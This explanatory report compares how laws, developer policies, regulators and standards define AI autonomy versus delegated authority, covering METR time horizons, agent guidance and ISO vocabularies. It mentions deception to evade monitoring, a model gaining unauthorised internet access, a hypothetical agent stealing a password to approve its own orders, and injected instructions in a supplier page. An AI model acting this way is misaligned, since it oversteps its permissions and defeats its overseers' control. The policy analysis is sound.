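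Developers will have to report certain incidents to a new state office, including some in which a model acts with freedom that nobody gave it. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists loss of control that causes death or injury. It also lists cases in which a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

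### How developers split "autonomy" into narrower thresholds

Developers set capability thresholds before any law required them to, and several at first used the word "autonomy" in them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four categories. The category combined several abilities, including surviving and replicating outside the company's control, acquiring resources and doing AI research.

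OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and tracked "AI self-improvement" instead. A model reaches the high threshold if it helps each of OpenAI's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would. The company moved "long-range autonomy" and "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a list of topics for further research.

Anthropic made a similar change. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models with "low-level autonomous capabilities" and for models that made catastrophic misuse much easier. The October 2024 version replaced the autonomy criterion with a test of whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. A model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours would reach a checkpoint and be tested more closely.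 Google DeepMind also had an autonomy threshold in 2024 and removed it in 2025.

The narrower thresholds are easier to test and to act on. A model that can do a researcher's job and one that can copy itself to rented servers could both count as autonomous, but they call for different tests and safeguards. The first may speed up AI development while doing exactly what its users ask, whereas the second might escape its users' control.

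These thresholds still measured capability. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 comes closer to combining capability with delegated authority. One threat it describes is sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and conceal their actions. Reliance and access depend on what people entrust to a system, so a moderately capable model could meet this description if a company entrusted enough to it.

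### What an autonomy evaluation measures

The best-known measurement of this kind is the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

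1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check.
2. It pays experts to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
3. It gives the model tools and runs it six times on each task, then checks the results for cheating.
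4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β describes how quickly the model's success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. The horizon at 80% reliability is *h* divided by 4^(1/β), so if β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours has an 80% horizon of three hours. A buyer who wants to leave a model alone with important work would care more about the lower figure, and might want far better odds than 80%.

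Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the figures for the two Claude models below. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published that November, includes tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts recent models' horizons at about a working week, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

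| Model | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Faisal |

The update also included work that needs judgement, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do at, say, choosing a supplier.

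The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizon estimated for any one model. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A law that applied to models with a horizon above 40 hours could include or exclude the same model depending on the statistical method.

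A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long a person needs to do them. METR says it is not the length of time a model can run unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The script that orders paper whenever stock runs low can run for years without attention, but it would fail nearly every task in METR's collection.

The time horizon also does not measure how much a model is permitted to do. METR gives every model the same generous authority, letting it work through tasks without a person approving each step, so differences in the results come mainly from the models and the software around them. In effect, the test measures capability. A model's time horizon stays the same if a firm has it draft purchase orders for a person to place. Measuring how much freedom users give agents requires records of actual use.

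### A weak model with broad permissions, and a strong one with none

Suppose a software company builds a bookkeeping agent on a small, freely available model, trained with far less than 10^25 operations. Forty thousand firms let the agent pay invoices with nobody checking. A criminal discovers that the model accepts a certain kind of forged invoice and sends one to every firm. If each firm loses $25,000, the total is $1 billion, the amount California uses to define a catastrophe.

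SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply, since the agent does not use a frontier model. This is a gap if the rules are meant to prevent losses on that scale, although their drafters were mainly thinking of weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. The EU has more room to act, because the Commission may consider a model's impact and number of business users. But under Recital 111 of the AI Act, systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". A provider could cite this to argue that a mediocre model should not be classed as posing systemic risk, even if many firms trust it with their money.

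The opposite case is a very strong model that only drafts text, as in arrangement (a) at the purchasing office. The model's provider has all the duties that apply to providers of systemic-risk models, but the office has none of them, and other customers probably give the same model much more freedom, so there is little overreach. The overreach would be more serious if a provider offered its model only inside a writing program, with no tools and no way to download it. Article 52 of the AI Act lets a provider argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it would have to convince the Commission.

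A model that only writes text can still be dangerous, because a person could follow its instructions for making a pathogen. The model needs no permission to act for this to happen, so it makes sense to test for weapons capability regardless of delegated authority. The criticism that the rules overreach is stronger for loss of control, which usually requires a model that can do more than produce text for a person to read.

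### Capability as a stand-in for later use

The best argument for capability tests is that nobody knows, when a model is released, what people will later allow it to do. A provider may release it for drafting text, and a customer may connect it to a bank account the following week. If the provider publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, anyone can run a copy without the provider's restrictions, and the provider cannot recall it. Evaluators can measure capability before release, so regulators use it as a stand-in for the most dangerous delegation likely to follow.

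This makes particular sense for models with many users. Suppose each business customer independently has a one in a thousand chance of giving a model broad permissions and hardly any supervision. With a hundred customers, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. With 10,000, the number at which Annex XIII presumes a high impact, it is more than 99.99%. A regulator can therefore safely assume that someone will run a popular model this way.

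But capability is a good measure of potential harm only when causing that harm takes skill. A more capable model can carry out a more damaging cyberattack, so testing a model's skill gives some idea of the worst that could happen. The bookkeeping agent, however, does harm because it is easily fooled, and a more capable model might have spotted the forged invoices.

Training compute is a less direct guide to the danger than capability is, because it only roughly indicates capability, which in turn indicates what people may delegate. Developers can also improve a finished model with better tools or more computing time per answer, which training compute doesn't measure. Recital 111 recognises part of this problem. It states that a model's full capabilities may become clearer only after release, and that thresholds should change as technology does.

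The defence is also weaker for models that developers use internally. SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risks from such use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. The developer knows what permissions the model will have because its own staff set them. It could record the model's access to code, computing power and security systems, and use those records along with the capability tests.

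### Models that exceed their permissions

Models sometimes do more than their permissions allow. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it paused training of its most capable models for eleven days in autumn 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Such cases support testing for capability, because restrictions that hold against a weak model may fail as models get stronger.

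A model's capabilities don't determine whether it will break a restriction. Two purchasing models may be equally able to find and use a manager's saved password, yet one reports it to the manager and the other uses it to approve its own orders. The EU Code calls such tendencies propensities and lists them separately from capabilities. The firm's technical controls matter too, since a stolen password isn't enough to approve an order if every approval also needs a code from the manager's phone. To find out whether a model will stay within its permissions, a developer therefore has to test its capabilities, its propensities and how well the restrictions hold.

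## Official guidance on AI agents

The rules for frontier models concern what a model can do before anyone gives it a task. Since 2025, public bodies have also written guidance for organisations that use models as AI agents, where permissions and approval steps matter from the start. Most of this guidance is advisory, and there is no agreed definition of an agent. Darous's *Agentic AI* (2026), an overview from the French data protection authority, notes that the OECD found about ten definitions in February 2026. Some definitions list mental abilities such as reasoning, others describe how the software works, and a few cover what people permit it to do.

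### Reasoning, planning and the number of agents

The October 2025 guidance from the Australian state of New South Wales relies most on mental abilities. It describes agents that can "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously" while people contribute little or nothing (quoted in Osmond and Jego's *Mind the Gap*, 2026). The word "can" makes this close to a capability test. The purchasing model would probably count as an agent even in arrangement (b), where a person approves every order, because it could do the job without that person.

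In a January 2026 report, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, defines "agentic AI" by both architecture and capabilities. The term covers language models, or similar general-purpose models, that developers have connected to tools such as databases, memory and operating systems. The ICO expects these systems to show four capabilities to some extent: perception, "planning or reasoning-like actions", action, and learning and memory. The report excludes chatbots without external tools, even those sold as agents. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, uses a broader definition. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that "uses language models to meet a goal", which would cover a chatbot that translates a letter.

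Two EU bodies reserve "agentic AI" for groups of agents. The *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes an AI agent as a single system that uses tools to achieve simple goals. Agentic AI coordinates several agents, plans, and keeps a memory from one task to the next. The report's example is a medical system in which one agent reads scans, another fetches patient records, a third suggests diagnoses and treatments, and a fourth coordinates the rest. Under this definition, the medical system is agentic AI even though it only makes suggestions. The purchasing model in (c) spends money unsupervised but does not qualify, because it is a single agent.

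The EDPS also writes that most products in use are individual agents in controlled environments "with significant human oversight", and that "for this reason" they are not agentic AI. The reason could be that there is only one agent, that people oversee it, or both. If oversight counts, a firm could keep its system from being classed as agentic AI by adding an approval step. But the same report describes agentic AI as ranging from systems that need some user input to fully autonomous ones, so it is unclear how much oversight would exclude a system.

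The European Commission's *European agentic AI landscape* (2025), which Osmond and Jego also quote, likewise calls agentic AI "a multi-agent system". Its definition also includes mental abilities, such as making "judgment calls", and "minimal human intervention". According to Darous, in its answers on agents under the AI Act, the Commission says only that people sometimes use "agentic AI" for more sophisticated configurations with several agents.

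The number of agents is a poor guide to risk. Singapore's regulator, IMDA, points out in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that a firm with several specialised agents can limit each one's tools and permissions separately, which is harder with a single agent that has access to everything. But several agents may also misunderstand each other or pass on a mistake. A purchasing office that split its model into three could become safer or less safe, depending on how it did so, but either way it would move closer to the EU bodies' definition.

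### Tools and permissions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines agents mainly by architecture. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a system with at least one generative AI model and software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". NIST says these systems "can be deployed with little to no human oversight", so it treats oversight as an organisation's choice rather than part of the definition of an agent.

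The request covers only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. The purchasing model in (a) is out of scope because it only drafts orders. It is in scope in (b) and (c), where it operates the ordering system, and so is the weaker model in (d). An approval step doesn't affect whether a system is in scope. This suits a request about security, because an attacker could hijack the model in (b) by hiding instructions in a supplier's web page, and the person approving its orders might not notice.

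*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new security threats and that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. NIST has also started an initiative to promote industry standards, shared protocols and research on agents' security and identity.

Singapore gives permissions the largest role. IMDA published the first version of its framework in January 2026 and version 1.5 in May. The framework loosely describes agents as systems that usually have some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps. It distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, from its "autonomy", the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely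 people are involved. IMDA adapts Feng and colleagues' levels into four degrees of involvement, ranging from a person who approves every action to one who only observes.

A software engineering agent illustrates the combinations:

| | Smaller action-space | Larger action-space |
|---|---|---|
| Less autonomy | Lists files, but needs approval to read one | Browses the web and changes files, but only with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure |
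| More autonomy | Searches and reads any file, but changes nothing | Browses the web and writes, tests and deploys code independently |

Both of these are parts of delegated authority. IMDA gives "authority, capabilities" as interchangeable names for action-space, but neither scale measures the model's skill. Arrangements (c) and (d) therefore get the same position on both scales, although (d) uses a much weaker model. IMDA's list of risk factors, which it calls non-exhaustive, includes task complexity and whether someone can reverse an action, but not how good the model is at the work. The framework partly makes up for this by advising organisations to test an agent's accuracy before deploying it.

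IMDA also treats an agent as less autonomous if its instructions set out a detailed procedure or if it has to pass an approval step, although these limits work differently. A model can misread or ignore its instructions, whereas a payment system that rejects unapproved orders will stop it. In advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, IMDA recommends enforcing approvals through system controls where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" limits written into its prompt.

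A case study in the framework shows how a company can set authority separately for each kind of action. Dayos, a software firm, uses an agent for internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and waits for an engineer's approval. The agent therefore has no single level of autonomy, much as the Defense Science Board found with military systems. The scores depend on judgement, though. Dayos treats access requests as fully reversible, but an employee who is given access to the wrong folder may read it before anyone withdraws the permission.

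The definitions compare as follows.

| Source | Mental abilities | Architecture | Permissions and oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Perceiving, reasoning, deciding, learning | Models, tools and memory | "Little or no human input" |
| ICO | Perception, "reasoning-like" planning, learning | Language or similar model with tools | Not in the definition |
| EDPS | Reasoning and planning | Several coordinated agents, with memory | Close oversight may exclude a system |
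| European Commission's landscape report | Reasoning and judgement | Several coordinated agents | "Minimal human intervention" |
| NIST | Planning | Generative model with software and tools | Tools are in the definition; approvals are a security measure |
| IMDA | Planning and deciding | Model, instructions, memory, tools and controls | Described separately, on two scales |

### Osmond and Jego's survey

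Osmond and Jego, two postgraduate researchers, harshly criticise the official definitions. In March 2026 they compared eleven texts with technical documentation from six companies that develop agents, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They judged each text against the features on which the companies most clearly agreed. Most of the texts come from governments and international bodies, but one is an academic working paper and another is a press release from the Bank of Singapore.

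They found four recurring errors:

- Many texts attribute human faculties such as reasoning and judgement to software that predicts text. The survey warns that regulators may then try to govern the model's supposed judgement instead of its permissions.
- The EDPS and the European Commission define agentic AI by the number of agents, although a single model with tools can do serious harm.
- The AI Act, NIST and others treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Osmond and Jego regard it as a difference in structure.
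- Some texts describe agents as learning from experience, when the model itself usually stays fixed and the software only adds stored text to its input.

The second criticism is sound, as the medical and purchasing examples show. The fourth is right about models but goes too far about systems. Osmond and Jego write that an agent with stored memories "has not changed at all". But if the purchasing model saves a note that a certain supplier's invoices never need checking, its behaviour next month will differ from what the firm tested, even though the model is the same. A regulator would then have good reason to ask for another test.

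The survey's abstract claims more broadly that legal definitions "consistently conflate model capability with agentic architecture". The main evidence is the G7's guidance for "advanced AI", which the G7 defines as the most advanced foundation models and generative systems. Osmond and Jego object that a state-of-the-art model used only to write text has no agency, whereas an older, smaller model is highly agentic if it runs in a loop and can change a database. This contrast, between arrangements (a) and (d), is a good reason not to use the G7's category as a definition of agents. But the G7 did not offer it as one, and focusing on the most capable models makes sense for risks such as help with weapons. The other texts mostly have different faults, so "consistently" is an overstatement.

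Some of the criticism also rests on old or second-hand texts. Osmond and Jego faulted Singapore's general AI framework of 2020 for not defining agentic AI and for describing a system without human oversight as having "full control". Singapore had released a framework for agentic AI more than two months before their survey. The government's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says the new framework builds on the 2020 one, so the older text is still relevant, but it was no longer Singapore's main guidance on agents. For NIST, they used the general risk framework of 2023, although NIST's January 2026 request described agents as a model plus software and tools, much as the survey recommends.

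Osmond and Jego took part of the ICO's definition from Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, a law firm's summary in which agents "plan, reason, take actions and learn". Their version therefore lacks the ICO's more careful term, "reasoning-like". They also read the ICO's warning about purposes "being set too broadly" as a fear that an AI will broaden its own purpose, but the ICO was referring to purposes set by organisations. The ICO's report names access to data and tools among the choices that "really matter", so it agrees with Osmond and Jego more than the survey suggests.

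Osmond and Jego blame these errors on a lack of engineers among the drafters. They may be right about some texts, but IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies.

### Does a loop make a system autonomous?

The survey's main technical argument is that autonomy depends on whether a system runs in a loop. An ordinary chatbot reads a prompt and writes an answer. In an agent, a program treats the model's output as a request to use a tool, carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the task is finished or the program stops it. Osmond and Jego argue that a system either has this loop or does not, so autonomy is "not a 'level' or a slider".

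The loop matters because it lets a model see the results of its actions, correct itself and keep going. But (b) and (c) can use the same loop, with a person approving every order in (b) and only orders above 5,000 euros in (c). If one order in ten exceeds that limit, the person checks 10% of orders in (c). The firm could choose any share between 10% and 100% by changing the limit. Loops also differ in their tools, spending limits and the number of steps they may take before stopping.

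Elsewhere in the survey, Osmond and Jego define autonomy as "the absence of a human confirmation step" between the model's output and the action. This criterion is different from having a loop, and a system can meet it for some actions and not for others. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, argues that even being an agent is a matter of degree, depending on how open-ended the system's goals are, how complex its actions are and how well it adapts.

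A test based on the loop would also miss some risky systems and cover some that pose little risk. Suppose a firm's software sends each incoming invoice to a language model, which replies once with an amount, and ordinary code pays that amount without anyone checking it. The test would miss this system because it has no loop. It would cover an AI research assistant that searches a library catalogue five times before answering, even though that assistant can do little harm.

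Legislators may still want a yes-or-no test, because a company needs to know whether a rule applies to it. Whether a system uses tools in a loop is a reasonable test for calling it an AI agent, but this test doesn't measure how much authority the agent has.

### The definition that the survey proposes

Osmond and Jego propose their own definition of agentic AI, drawn from the companies' documentation. They describe it as an "autonomous computational system" that works towards set goals by "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". It acts through tools, outside systems and other agents, and needs only "minimal human intervention" once it has been given objectives. It also adapts to human feedback and operates within "prescribed instructions and guardrails".

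The proposal improves on definitions that list only mental abilities, because it mentions tools and guardrails, but it repeats most of the faults that the survey criticises. It uses "perceiving" and "planning", which the survey objects to in the New South Wales guidance. "Minimal" intervention is a matter of degree, and "adapting its behaviour" is unclear in the same way as "learning". A strict reader could take "tools, external systems, and other agents" to mean that a lone agent doesn't qualify. The definition also explains an autonomous system as one that acts autonomously, and it doesn't mention the loop.

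The definition would be easy to avoid if it were used as a legal test. The purchasing model in (b) needs a person's approval for every order, so human intervention is not minimal and the definition excludes the model. If operating within guardrails is part of the definition, it also excludes an agent that steals a manager's password to approve its own orders, and an agent that a careless firm releases without guardrails. Agents like these two are the ones a safety rule most needs to cover. A drafter could fix this by requiring guardrails in a separate clause, as a duty of whoever runs the agent.

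The survey is right that permissions deserve more attention than a model's supposed reasoning, but it assumes that permissions always hold. It describes an agent's behaviour as "strictly bounded" by its prompt, its tool permissions and the surrounding software. A prompt does not strictly bound a model's behaviour, as IMDA recognises in its advice on OpenClaw. Technical permissions are more reliable, but whether they hold can depend on how capable the agent is.

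### What users let agents do

Definitions and written permissions do not show how much authority people actually give their agents. The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company analysed interactive sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 actions that other companies' agents took through its API. It used Claude to classify much of the data, without people reading the conversations.

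Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also learning to trust the tool and trying more ambitious work.

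Run length is a rough measure of delegated authority, because a user who lets the agent do anything may still give it a twenty-second task. Automatic approval is a more direct measure. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this rose to more than 40%. Some of the increase may come from selection, since people who distrust the tool are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

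Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, so their oversight did not simply fall as they delegated more. The company also says they may have interrupted more because they took on harder tasks that needed more correction.

Anthropic writes that these results suggest a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than they exercise. It compares the 99.9th-percentile run, about 42 minutes, with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the horizon measures how long tasks take a person, not the model, and allows the model to fail half the time. The smooth rise in run length is better evidence that users give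 models less autonomy than they can handle, but it doesn't show how much more authority users could safely give.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), divided delegated authority into decisions about what to do and decisions about how to do it. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made on average about 70% of the first kind but only 20% of the second. Each prompt led to about ten actions, and sometimes more than a hundred. Such an agent has a lot of freedom over how to do a task but much less over what to do, so it is hard to say whether it works with the "minimal human intervention" that several definitions mention.

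In both studies, the Claude Code figures cover only sessions in which a user takes part. Anthropic acknowledges that the non-interactive use it left out of the second study is a substantial share of activity. That use includes agents that run unattended, which matter most for a rule about unsupervised systems. The data from other companies' agents fill only part of this gap. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of those agents' actions, but Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share was 67% for complex tasks and 87% for the simplest ones.

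In a footnote, Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product, and "not a fixed property of a model or system". On this view, testing an agent before release cannot fully establish its autonomy, so the company recommends monitoring agents in use. It also advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action, because it expects this to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but the example of the four hundred purchase orders approved unread suggests that its point about approvals is plausible. A regulator could instead require that someone is able to follow the agent's work and stop it in time, although that would be harder to inspect than an approval button.

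## Technical standards: ISO, IEC and NIST definitions

Most official guidance on agents describes them as autonomous to some degree, but almost all of them would count as automated instead under the main international vocabulary for AI, which comes from ISO and IEC. These two organisations write standards through committees of national standards bodies. Their standards are voluntary, but buyers write them into contracts, and in the EU some can help a company show that it has obeyed the law.

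### ISO/IEC 22989: a system that can change its own goal

ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), calls a system autonomous only if it is "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that merely works without human intervention "under specified conditions" is automated. The purchasing model in arrangement (c), which places small orders unattended, is automated. It would be autonomous if it could switch by itself from buying stock to investing the firm's cash.

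The standard defines an AI agent as an "automated entity" and a robot as an "automation system". It also has a note that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of automation". This is the OECD's sentence from 2019 with "autonomy" changed to "automation".

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) reproduces these levels from the standard:

| Level | Description |
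|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions are automatic, but an outside agent stays in control |
| Conditional automation | The system keeps up a specific task, with an outside agent ready to take over |
| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| Full automation | The system is capable of performing its whole mission without outside intervention |

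Like Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this one measures different things at different levels. The lower levels describe who is in control, while the top level describes what the system can do. The purchasing model in (b) could do the whole job, which suggests full automation, but a person approves every order, which suggests partial automation.

ISO/IEC defines autonomy as an ability, but it defines the opposite, "heteronomy", as the condition of "operating under the constraint of" outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that could rewrite its own goals, but has a supervisor watching it with a stop button, therefore seems to meet both definitions.

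AI agents also make it harder to say what counts as changing a goal. A purchasing model told to keep the shelves full may set itself the goal of finding a second supplier. Many agents are already autonomous if such intermediate goals count. But if only the final goal counts, even a model that steals a manager's password to approve its own orders is merely automated, because it is still trying to keep the shelves full.

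The definition dates from 2022 and is still current. National bodies finished voting on a draft amendment in November 2025, but the draft adds terms for generative AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), a notice from the German standards body. The catalogue entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), gives March 2027 as the publication date.

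### ISO 8373: a robot that can do its job from sensing

ISO's robotics committee sets a much lower bar for autonomy. Its *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO 8373, 2021) defines autonomy as the "ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing", without human intervention. This is a test of capability, and a machine must meet it to some degree to count as a robot. An arm that a person operates from a distance doesn't meet it, so the standard calls it a "robotic device".

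A note suggests judging a robot's degree of autonomy by the quality of its decisions and its independence from people, but doesn't explain how to combine the two. A robot that makes poor decisions without supervision would rate low on the first criterion and high on the second.

A draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the definition and describes several operating modes, based on how far the operator intervenes. In semi-autonomous mode, the program and the operator control the robot's motion together, and either can override the other. For example, the operator may take over the steering, or the program may brake to avoid a collision. In autonomous mode, the robot completes its assigned mission without direct human intervention.

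In the draft, a robot's autonomy is an ability, but its mode depends on how people are running it. A highly autonomous robot can spend all day in manual mode. This comes close to separating capability from delegated authority, although the draft uses the same word for both.

Other ISO committees have their own terms. The earth-moving machinery committee defines levels of "automation and autonomy" together in *Earth-moving machinery — Vocabulary and taxonomy for automation and autonomy*.

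### ALFUS: three ratings

Before its current work on the security of AI agents, NIST sponsored an attempt to measure autonomy. A working group of US government laboratories, military users and contractors began meeting in 2003 to find common terms for unmanned vehicles and robots. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) sets out the resulting framework, which is not a formal standard.

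ALFUS defines autonomy as a system's "own ability" to sense, plan, decide and act "to achieve its goals as assigned". People assign the goals, so a system can be fully autonomous under ALFUS without any of the freedom that ISO/IEC 22989 requires. The framework rates a system from 0 to 10 on three axes:

- Human independence depends on matters such as the share of mission time in which operators intervene, and whether they steer the machine or only assign it a mission.
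- Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks and decisions, the planning that the system must do on the way, and any teamwork with other machines.
- Environmental complexity covers terrain, obstacles, weather and similar conditions. One proposed measure is the number of moves open to a robot divided by the number that are correct. On an empty, flat field every move is correct, so the ratio is 1. If no move is correct, the ratio is infinite.

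To rate a system, evaluators divide its mission into small tasks, score each task on the measures for each axis, and average the scores up to the mission level. The method was unfinished. In the framework's example, a task scores 6 on a measure with a weight of 1 and 8 on a measure with a weight of 1.2. The combined score is given as (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8, but dividing by the sum of the weights, as a weighted average normally does, gives 7.1.

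Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to explain why three axes are needed. It completes a cycle without help, but engineers don't regard it as highly autonomous because its task and surroundings are so simple. However, Huang and colleagues also use "level of autonomy" to mean human independence alone, with the other two axes as context. By that definition, a washing machine has a high level of autonomy, and quoting that number without the context will mislead people.

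Averaging the three ratings would be worse. Suppose a warehouse has a robot that fetches goods, and its managers consider some changes:

| Arrangement | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed orders, moderately busy aisles, staff involved about half the time | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Same orders and staffing, but forklifts now share the aisles | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
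| Same orders and aisles, but staff rarely step in | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Simple trips between two points, same aisles, staff rarely step in | 2 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The average rises from 5 to 6 if either forklifts arrive or staff withdraw, although the first change calls for better sensors and the second for a way to notice trouble. In the last row, staff have withdrawn just as far, but the work is simpler, so the average doesn't change. A rule requiring a supervisor at level 6 and above would exempt that robot. The ratings in the first and last rows come from Huang and colleagues, who give them as an example of equal totals. They considered a single index "over-simplified" and did not settle whether the total was useful for comparing designs.

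In ALFUS, "human independence" mixes a system's capability with how much it operates without human intervention. ALFUS explains the term by how well a system can sense, plan and act, but measures it partly by how long operators intervene. A robot that often gets stuck could therefore get the same rating as a capable robot whose supervisor often intervenes unnecessarily.

An article in eVTOL News, an aviation publication, rejects such scales. It argues that for any given task a system is either autonomous or supervised, and that it is autonomous only when the user delegates authority. This delegation test is clear for a single task, but a robot with dozens of tasks can be autonomous in some and supervised in others, which still puts the robot as a whole somewhere in between.

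Legislators could use one idea from ALFUS. Huang and colleagues suggest that risk grows with the gap between what a mission requires and what the system can do. If the forklift aisles require a robot to handle an environmental complexity of 8 and it can handle only 5, the shortfall is a warning even if the robot's own ratings look modest. The same comparison would also show the risk in arrangement (d), in which a weak model places orders unattended.

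### The same warehouse robot under all three documents

One example is a robot that carries shelves to packing stations. Warehouse software assigns it a shelf to fetch, and the robot uses its sensors to plan a route and avoid people. It cannot choose other work or leave the building. The table compares the robot running alone with the same robot when a staff member approves each trip.

| Document | Running alone | Staff approve each trip |
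|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Automated, not autonomous | Automated, not autonomous |
| ISO 8373 | Autonomous to a degree | Autonomous to the same degree |
| ALFUS | High human independence; low mission complexity, fairly low environmental complexity | Lower human independence; the rest unchanged |

The robot is autonomous under ISO 8373 because it can do its intended task using what it senses, but only automated under ISO/IEC 22989 because it cannot change that task. Neither classification depends on the approval step, since both definitions concern what the robot can do. ALFUS does take the approvals into account, but how much they matter depends on the measure. A system whose decisions a person approves rates about 4 on the ALFUS reference scale, whereas an evaluator who timed the interventions might find that a few seconds per trip hardly matter.

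*Autonomous systems*, a glossary from the German research institute bidt, quotes the EU's new machinery regulation, which calls mobile machinery autonomous if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". The shelf robot would qualify if its safety functions work this way. bidt objects that if one of those functions were no longer guaranteed, the machine would stop counting as "autonomous", when it should stop counting as "safe". Read literally, the definition excludes machines whose safety functions have failed, which are the most dangerous ones.

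### How the standard could mislead users of the AI Act

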